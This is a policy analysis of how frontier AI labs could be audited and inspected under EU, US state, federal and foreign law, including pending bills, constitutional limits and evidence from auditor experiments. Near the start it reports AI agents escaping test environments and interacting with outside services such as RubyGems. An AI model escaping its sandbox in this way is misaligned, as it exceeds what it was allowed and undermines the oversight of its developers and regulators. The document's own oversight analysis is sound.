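Critics of the investigation rely on the Act's text. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before a company releases it or puts it into service. The preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this exemption to testing aimed at a future product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's guidance to companies, *Scope and objectives*, states that such activities fall outside the law.

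Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law's drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. Four members of the European Parliament also think the rules do not apply to testing, and say this leaves Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

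The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its position that a developer's duties on systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Another part of the Act gives this some support, since developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. Soares also reports that the Commission faulted OpenAI for failing to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A duty to report that incident would mean that the Act covers at least some of what happens in testing.

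Even so, the Commission does not seem to want to police every test. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behavior in AI, makes a different argument for covering unreleased models. It says the Act may apply once a company starts using a model internally, or once staff in the EU use the model's output. On this view, a lab whose staff had worked with an unreleased model for six months could not call the whole period testing.

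The critics' reading fits the text better when a model never leaves its test environment. The Commission's case is stronger if the model escapes, because breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as research. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, so the exclusion may not cover an accidental escape. The courts have not settled the question.

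Even if the Commission won that argument, it might not be able to prevent the next escape. If its power begins when a model harms someone in the EU, it cannot inspect the test environment beforehand. To do that, it would have to defend its broader claim that a developer's duties begin with the training run.

### State laws in the US

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any.

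California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law gives officials no right to enter a lab and check whether its reports are true, so they would have to rely on the state's general powers of investigation. The law does protect employees who disclose serious dangers, which gives the state another way to learn that a lab's report is false.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

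Illinois went further with SB 315, the first US law to require a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers. California's legislature had passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed.

The Illinois law requires an outside audit but does not create state inspectors. The audit covers only compliance, and the company chooses its auditor, whereas a pathogen laboratory cannot choose its federal inspectors.

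In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel those laws, because only Congress or a court can do that. But until the challenges are resolved, developers cannot be sure which state requirements will last.

### Federal testing by agreement

Congress has not given any agency a general power to inspect frontier developers, although several bills would. CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after release. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI could not use them to search a lab's records or test a model the lab had not offered.

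An executive order of June 2, 2026 allows the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but disclaims any power to license them. Thirty days may be enough to test for known dangers, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. But a lab may use a model internally for months, and officials see it only near the end of that period.

The companies appear to defer to the government more than these documents require. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers until US officials had examined them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which also suggests that it has considerable influence without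 a licensing law. A company that wants government contracts, or fears export controls, has reason to agree to a voluntary request.

Federal agencies also have compulsory powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents on October 14, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarizes. A company can contest such a demand in court. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can inspect an AI lab's offices, as it can most private workplaces, but only for dangers to the people who work there, such as a blocked fire exit. Its inspectors could not ask about a model's ability to design a virus.

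### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, but it also depends on the companies' permission. Anthropic did not give it early access to Mythos 5.1, which launched on September 1, 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model when it was released. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

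China has broader powers on paper. Under Article 19 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, authorities can inspect services, and companies must explain their training data and algorithms and provide technical help. But Article 2 excludes companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese lab's unreleased models may therefore be exempt from these inspections, much as critics say unreleased models are exempt from the EU's AI Act.

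### A surprise visit under the Fourth Amendment

If Congress created AI inspectors and they arrived unannounced at a lab, asking to read the logs of its AI agents, the lab could invoke the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with a business owner who had refused entry to a workplace safety inspector without a warrant, even though Congress had authorized such inspections without one. The inspector had tried to enter the back rooms of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, in 1975. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process.

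The AI lab could refuse entry in the same way, but inspectors could still arrive unannounced with a warrant. An agency does not need evidence of a violation to get a warrant for a routine inspection. It can instead show that it chose the business under a neutral plan, and it can get the warrant in advance without telling the owner. A plan to visit each frontier developer twice a year, on randomly chosen dates, would probably qualify.

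The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect inspectors to call. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police without a warrant had found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- the regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants
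- the law tells owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what officials may search

AI labs would have trouble qualifying as a closely regulated industry today. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licenses and must meet sanitary standards. A frontier developer whose main duties are to publish plans and report incidents has even less reason to expect a search than a hotel does.

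The government would have some good replies. Officials could argue that training a frontier model poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare," whereas the Court distinguished hotels partly because running one does not. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court also said that an industry can qualify without a long history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example. The government's argument would be much stronger if Congress passed a detailed law on licensing and inspecting AI labs. Officials would still have to show why they could not get a warrant before each visit.

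*Patel* matters even if inspectors only ask for records. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. An AI lab would probably have the same right to review if officials demanded its logs on the spot.

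This could delay an inspection long enough for someone to alter the evidence. The Court suggested that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until a hearing. Guarding a lab's logs would be harder, because an employee could delete them remotely. Inspectors would need a legal order to preserve the data and a technician who could make an independent copy or confirm that nobody had changed the original.

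Officials could also get consent in advance. Defense contractors accept security reviews to keep their clearances, and Congress could attach similar terms to AI contracts. A developer could avoid those terms by declining the contract. A law that made consent a condition of training any frontier model would be harder to defend in court, since the company would have to give up a constitutional protection to stay in business.

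### Trade secrets in government hands

An inspector inside a lab will probably see trade secrets, such as training methods or the design of a safeguard. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on what the government owes a company for revealing its trade secrets.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when judging competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it destroys their value by revealing them.

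The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the government could owe compensation if it broke that guarantee. After 1978, companies knew that the agency might disclose safety data, and they submitted the data anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides.

An inspector could therefore study a lab's training methods without the government owing the lab compensation under *Monsanto*, as long as officials kept the methods secret. The government might owe compensation if officials published the methods or used them to help a rival. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying by law which findings officials may disclose and which they must protect.

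A warning in the law might not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government could not take part of farmers' raisin crops without payment merely because it allowed them to sell the rest. Chief Justice Roberts contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, for which permission to sell is a special benefit. The government would argue that a frontier model is more like a pesticide, and the developer would argue that it is an ordinary product.

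Under *Monsanto*, a company generally has a claim for money after a disclosure, not a right to stop the inspection. Money may be an adequate remedy when an agency publishes a test result too early, but it would be a poor one if someone stole model weights from a government computer, because compensation would not get the copies back.

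## Should the auditors be officials or licensed private firms?

A developer worried about its trade secrets may prefer a private auditor under contract to an official with a warrant. Bills in Congress propose both approaches. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would rely on private firms, some of them licensed by the government, to examine the whole company, including the models it uses internally. The American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency review individual powerful models before they are released to customers.

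### The FRONTIER Act

Under the text introduced in the House of Representatives, the yearly compliance audit of large developers would have to be independent: neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to any records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, without redactions, but the developer could require it to read documents on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

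An independent verification organization (IVO) would continuously assess the biggest developers' safeguards. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. The report would have to describe any important limits on what the IVO could see.

After a report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included the opinion. If the IVO later learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who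 could suspend the model.

The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer's plan is inadequate but the danger is not imminent. The developer must describe what it will do, and it faces a penalty if it misses the deadline or misrepresents its actions. The bill does not directly require the developer to adopt the IVO's recommendations, and it leaves the government to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. A weak rule would let a developer receive repeated bad opinions without having to correct the problems.

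The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and each day counts separately, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. A developer that refused an IVO access to its records could face this penalty.

To get a license, a firm would submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods, the qualifications of its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the firm was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if:

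- the plan was materially misleading, or the firm seriously departed from it
- the firm lost its independence
- models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected
- new technology made its methods obsolete
- it broke its other duties under the law

The third ground does not apply if the firm had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report faults in writing.

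Losing its license is also almost the only penalty an IVO would risk. The bill forbids a firm to lie in its reports but sets no fine for doing so, although other laws against deceiving the government might apply. If a model the firm assessed causes a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or the families of those killed, could sue the firm, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Few firms would assess a technology that could cause billions of dollars in damage without some protection from lawsuits, but with protection this broad, a careless firm could remain careless until the government noticed.

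The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable firm was licensed, the biggest developers would have a year to hire an auditor. Even if that first license came as soon as the rules were ready, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring one.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced this bill in September 2026 and introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological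 or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

That deadline protects companies from officials who might block a model by never finishing the review. It also means a model could reach the public unreviewed because the NSA was short of staff. A developer that shipped a major update every month could have two reviews open at once. The NSA would be most likely to run late when it was busiest, which might also be when AI was progressing fastest.

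The bill's pre-release review by the NSA is closer to licensing than to auditing. The NSA would learn what the model can do, but the review would come too late to prevent harm from months of internal use, and it would not show whether the company's safety staff could delay a launch. Still, the bill goes well beyond the voluntary federal testing that President Trump's June order allows.

### Prospects in the new Congress

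Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September its lead author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a hearing or a floor vote. The American AI Security Act is before the same committee and the House Intelligence Committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

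Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is revising the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

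The two authors seem to disagree mainly over state law. The July text would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers for audits, transparency and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published at the time names the Illinois audit law as one of the text's targets. On November 19 she published a new summary under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not yet released the full text.

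Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Pramila Jayapal, also a Democrat, has proposed a much larger role for officials. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and to show in isolated government testing facilities that high-risk systems were safe. She has not introduced it as a bill.

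Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing." In September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that included safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law that relies on private auditors would be easier to present as an extension of that accord than one that gives the NSA a say over releases. Gottheimer's bill has a different political advantage, since it concerns national security and has a Republican co-author.

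### The case for private auditors

Few people can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model, and they are expensive to hire. A private firm can pay them more than a federal agency can. It can also hire a foreign specialist or bring in a virologist for two weeks. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract such work, but the IVO would remain responsible for the result.

Private firms can also change their methods faster. An agency that wants to replace an outdated test may have to propose a rule, take comments and defend the rule in court. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification organizations, wants the government to define the outcome it expects and let competing assessors decide how to measure it. Under the FRONTIER Act, which broadly follows this approach, each applicant would propose its own methods, so one firm's test might reveal a danger that another firm's test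 missed.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that if one agency does all the auditing, its mistakes affect every developer, and whoever controls it gains a great deal of influence over the industry. Having several supervised auditors would spread that influence. Staff may also be more candid with a private auditor than with an official who could prosecute their employer.

Competition can also make audits weaker, though. A developer choosing between two licensed firms has a reason to pick the more lenient one, which gives both firms a reason to be lenient. The licensing rules are supposed to prevent this by setting a minimum standard, but regulators would have to notice when a firm that met the standard on paper was going easy on its clients. Accidents would rarely expose such a firm, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor.

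### The case for officials

Some of the knowledge an auditor needs is secret. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, a tester may need to know which steps past weapons programs failed at. The NSA knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that private testers have never seen. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer argues outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. An IVO employee with a clearance could see some of this material, but only if an agency agreed to share it.

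Officials can also act on what they find. An IVO that discovered a dangerous model would have to spend days persuading the Secretary of Commerce to stop it. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would normally have to carry out the reviewer's recommendations before releasing a model. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* says the NSA would have "full access" for its review.

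Most important, the NSA would not depend on the developer for its income. The August plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would also let government officials examine developers. The group welcomed the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments but complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July text does let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident. But the bill's list of incidents does not include misleading an assessor, so an engineer who knew that her company had misled its IVO would need another way to report it.

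But the NSA has interests of its own. Part of its job is to break into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds new ways in would help it do that. The agency might advise a developer to remove that ability from the public version and then want to use it. It might also prefer to keep a newly found software flaw secret rather than tell the people who could fix it. Britain took laboratory inspections away from its agriculture department partly to avoid a similar conflict of interest. Gottheimer's bill would also involve the Commerce and Defense Departments, which might help if they had enough expertise to disagree with the NSA.

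### What the companies want

OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told lawmakers that the company supported the Act's provision on independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had previously backed state laws but never a federal requirement for outsiders to assess its work.

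In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing, with government power to block models that fail. In September, he urged every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. New Jersey 101.5 reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges and company laptops.

Both companies have an interest in which design wins. They already work with outside evaluators, so a law requiring such work would cost them less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The July text would also have replaced several state laws with one federal standard. A company that must have an auditor will also prefer one it can choose. Their arguments may still be right, and Amodei's wish to let the government block models goes further than a company seeking only good publicity would need to. But their support is weak evidence that the FRONTIER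 Act's audits would be strict.

Third-party auditing may still make a law easier to pass. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that it already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors chosen by the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since the 1990s, the state has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested whether different rules would make the auditors more honest. They also ran the experiment that doubled inspections of Indian plants.

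The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. A lottery assigned these plants their auditors, and a common pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, so no auditor could win business by pleasing a plant. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

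Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

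The experiment used only private firms as auditors, so it is evidence that private auditors can do honest work. It is also evidence against letting the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would.

| Gujarat's new rules | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|
| A lottery assigned the auditor | The developer chooses its auditor and its licensed assessor |
| A common pool paid a fixed price | The developer pays; the fee for the yearly audit cannot depend on the result |
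| Technicians rechecked a random sample | The government may order a repeat assessment but does not have to |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No reward for accuracy; an assessor can lose its license |

The bill adopts only one of the four changes, the rechecks, and only partly. Its ban on fees that depend on the result addresses a cruder problem than the one in Gujarat. Auditors there had a reason to write good reports even without a bonus, because the plant could hire someone else the next year.

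Duflo and colleagues introduced the main changes together, so their overall result cannot show how much each one contributed. If most of the benefit came from the rechecks, the FRONTIER Act could gain much of it by making rechecks routine. If most of it came from the lottery and the common pool, the bill would need a larger change.

Some of the lesson may not carry over to AI. A technician can check an auditor's chimney reading by measuring again, but two experts can honestly disagree about whether a safety case is adequate. Rechecks would therefore work better for facts, such as whether a test produced the reported score, than for the final judgment. A yearly lottery would also expose each developer's secrets to one firm after another and force every new assessor to learn the company's systems from the start. Assigning an IVO for three or four years would reduce both problems. The bill already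 has the government collect fees from large developers to run a registration system, so a further fee for assessments would fit its approach.

### Who checks the auditors?

American investors learned in 2001 that the energy company Enron had hidden huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues take as a model for supervising AI auditors.

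The board inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the auditors can no longer sell them most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must change every five years.

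In 2023 the inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately choose riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence, and the accounts may still be accurate. That is still a high figure after two decades of inspection, in a profession with far more settled standards than AI auditing has.

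The firms being inspected can also cheat. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million after some of its staff used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect to revise the files in advance. Former employees of the board who had moved to KPMG helped obtain the lists. The AI field is small, so its supervisors, assessors and developers will probably hire from one another constantly.

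The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary some of the accounting board's powers. The office could demand an IVO's unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and it could order another assessment to validate the findings or check whether a developer had made the recommended repairs. The bill does not require regular inspection of the IVOs' work, though the licensing rules could. It would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry. Those reports might reveal a general problem, but they would not replace reviews of individual assessors' files.

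Pathogen oversight doesn't have this extra layer. Officials of the Select Agent Program inspect laboratories directly, and a laboratory can't replace an inspector who finds too many faults. That avoids the conflict of interest in Gujarat, but the inspectors still accepted Dugway's faulty method of killing anthrax for years. If an IVO missed such a fault, its supervisor could at least revoke its license. When government inspectors miss one, scrutiny usually comes from Congress, its auditors or the press, often years later.

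### Reviews for political ends

An official who can delay a release can hurt a company that the administration dislikes or help a rival. If a 60-day review ended on day 10 for one developer and day 60 for another, the difference might have nothing to do with safety, but outsiders would find that hard to establish because the NSA could classify its reasons. Gottheimer's deadline limits how long silence can delay a release, but it doesn't limit the content of the recommendations. Much would depend on whether a company could challenge a recommendation before a judge with access to the classified evidence.

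The FRONTIER Act contains more protection. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would limit the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model in an emergency. A first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. They therefore could not use that risk as a basis for informal pressure, but they could still make private requests for other reasons.

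The protection has gaps. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and would have to consult that officer about an emergency order but could ignore the advice. An administration could also put pressure on a developer through the developer's IVO. One ground for revoking an IVO's license is that new technology has made its methods obsolete, which will nearly always be arguable in AI. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on revocations, which would make an unjustified one more visible.

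A recent dispute shows why some lawmakers would worry about giving this power to the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The department says it followed proper procedure in the case that drew the most criticism, and the investigation has not established wrongdoing. But a secretary facing such questions would struggle to persuade the public that a decision about whether to suspend a model made on Nvidia's chips was based only on safety.

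Congress could give the licensing power to a separate board, as it did for accounting. That would give the assessors some independence from the president, though perhaps less than it appears. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting board's members and can remove them. It dismissed the board's chair in 2021, a few months after a change of president, and the next chair left in 2025 at the request of the commission's new head.

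## What practical obstacles would AI lab audits meet?

Any audit law first has to specify which developers it covers. The auditors then need enough qualified staff and a secure way to handle what they learn. They also have to keep up with developers that change their models every few weeks and may rent computers in several countries.

### Who counts as a lab?

The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act classifies developers by training computation, then by revenue and AI spending. Anyone who starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a frontier developer, who must report safety incidents and publish a report with each release. Only large frontier developers need a yearly audit. These are developers with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months. The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion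 and AI spending of at least $10 billion, also need a licensed assessor. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward these thresholds.

The EU's threshold is a tenth as high. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The table applies both rules to four invented institutions.

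| Institution | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties under the FRONTIER Act | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $30 billion | $60 billion | Yearly audit and licensed assessor | Yes |
| Startup with no product | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | None | $3 billion | Incident reports | Yes |
| University group | 10<sup>23</sup> | $9 billion for the whole university | $40 million | None | No |
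| Developer of downloadable models | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $400 million | $2 billion | None | Yes |

The startup has trained a very large model, yet it would not need an auditor because it has earned nothing. If it used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a report either. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the model in an emergency, but would have little information to act on. A revenue test makes sense for a young company that can't afford an audit, but this one has spent $3 billion. Congress could close the gap by dropping the revenue test for developers that spend that much. California hasn't tried this. The main duties in its SB 53 also depend on revenue.

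The developer of downloadable models has enough money to qualify for an audit but has not used enough computation. If it later trained a model above the US threshold, an audit would be most useful before release, because an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

### Cheaper training and fixed thresholds

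A fixed computation threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models as training methods become more efficient. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>26</sup> next year and 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years. A newcomer could then train an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer under the bill.

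*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes other ways around a threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. The FRONTIER Act would still cover that developer because it trained the teacher, but would not cover a different company that trained a small model on the teacher's answers. A developer can also improve a model's results by running it longer on each question, which adds nothing to the total computing power used in training.

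The bill would have officials review the thresholds at least every two years, but it would only let them raise the thresholds. They could exempt harmless models that the rules had begun to cover, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover small models that became dangerous.

The EU has a more flexible rule. The Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. This fits the danger better than counting FLOP, but officials need evidence about a model's abilities before they know whether the stricter rules apply to it. The AI Office's first reported security questions went to developers of the most advanced models, so they did not test this power on a smaller one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still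 has to make.

### What an audit would cost a university

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for universities. A large university easily meets the revenue threshold, so it avoids an audit only because its researchers spend too little and use too little computing power.

The bill could still cover some university groups, because it counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning. If a group downloaded a model that had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and adjusted it slightly, the total would exceed the threshold. The text doesn't make clear whether the original run counts when someone else carried it out. If it counts, the group would have to publish a report before sharing its version. It would not need an audit, but the paperwork might discourage small teams from studying the most capable downloadable models.

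An audit would be much harder for a university group to handle than for a company. A company can assign a compliance department to answer an auditor's questions, but in a university group the researchers would probably have to answer them themselves.

How much audits would restrict researchers' freedom would depend on the rules. A pathogen laboratory needs approval before it changes the aim of a registered project. An AI group may change its experiments several times a week, so the same rule could stop it from following up an unexpected result. Confidentiality terms could delay papers, and a requirement for security clearances would exclude many foreign students.

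Universities cope with strict inspection when the hazard justifies it, and they hold more than a third of the registrations to work with select agents. But plague bacteria are as dangerous at a university as anywhere else, while university AI models are usually far smaller than those of the leading companies. Nuclear and chemical rules already treat small research facilities more lightly. An AI law could do the same by exempting small projects rather than all universities, so that a company could not avoid an audit by moving a large training run to a campus.

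*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research finding that models well below current compute thresholds can be dangerous, but that a threshold low enough to stop them would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business work. A rule aimed at particular kinds of model, such as those trained on virus genomes, would affect fewer researchers.

### Too few auditors

The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, a third of it from a loan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. That estimate covers testing, standards and monitoring of the field, but not inspections of companies.

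The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will politicize the findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

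Britain has invested much more. Its AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies that CAISI has about 30 people. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so CAISI's regular $10 million would pay for 28 of them and leave almost nothing for computers.

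The EU's AI Office had about 145 employees in August, an estimated 35 of whom supervised the most powerful models, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from Croatia's tportal, give almost the same number. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 additional people, but these may be the same team, since the numbers are so close. Eight research groups have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

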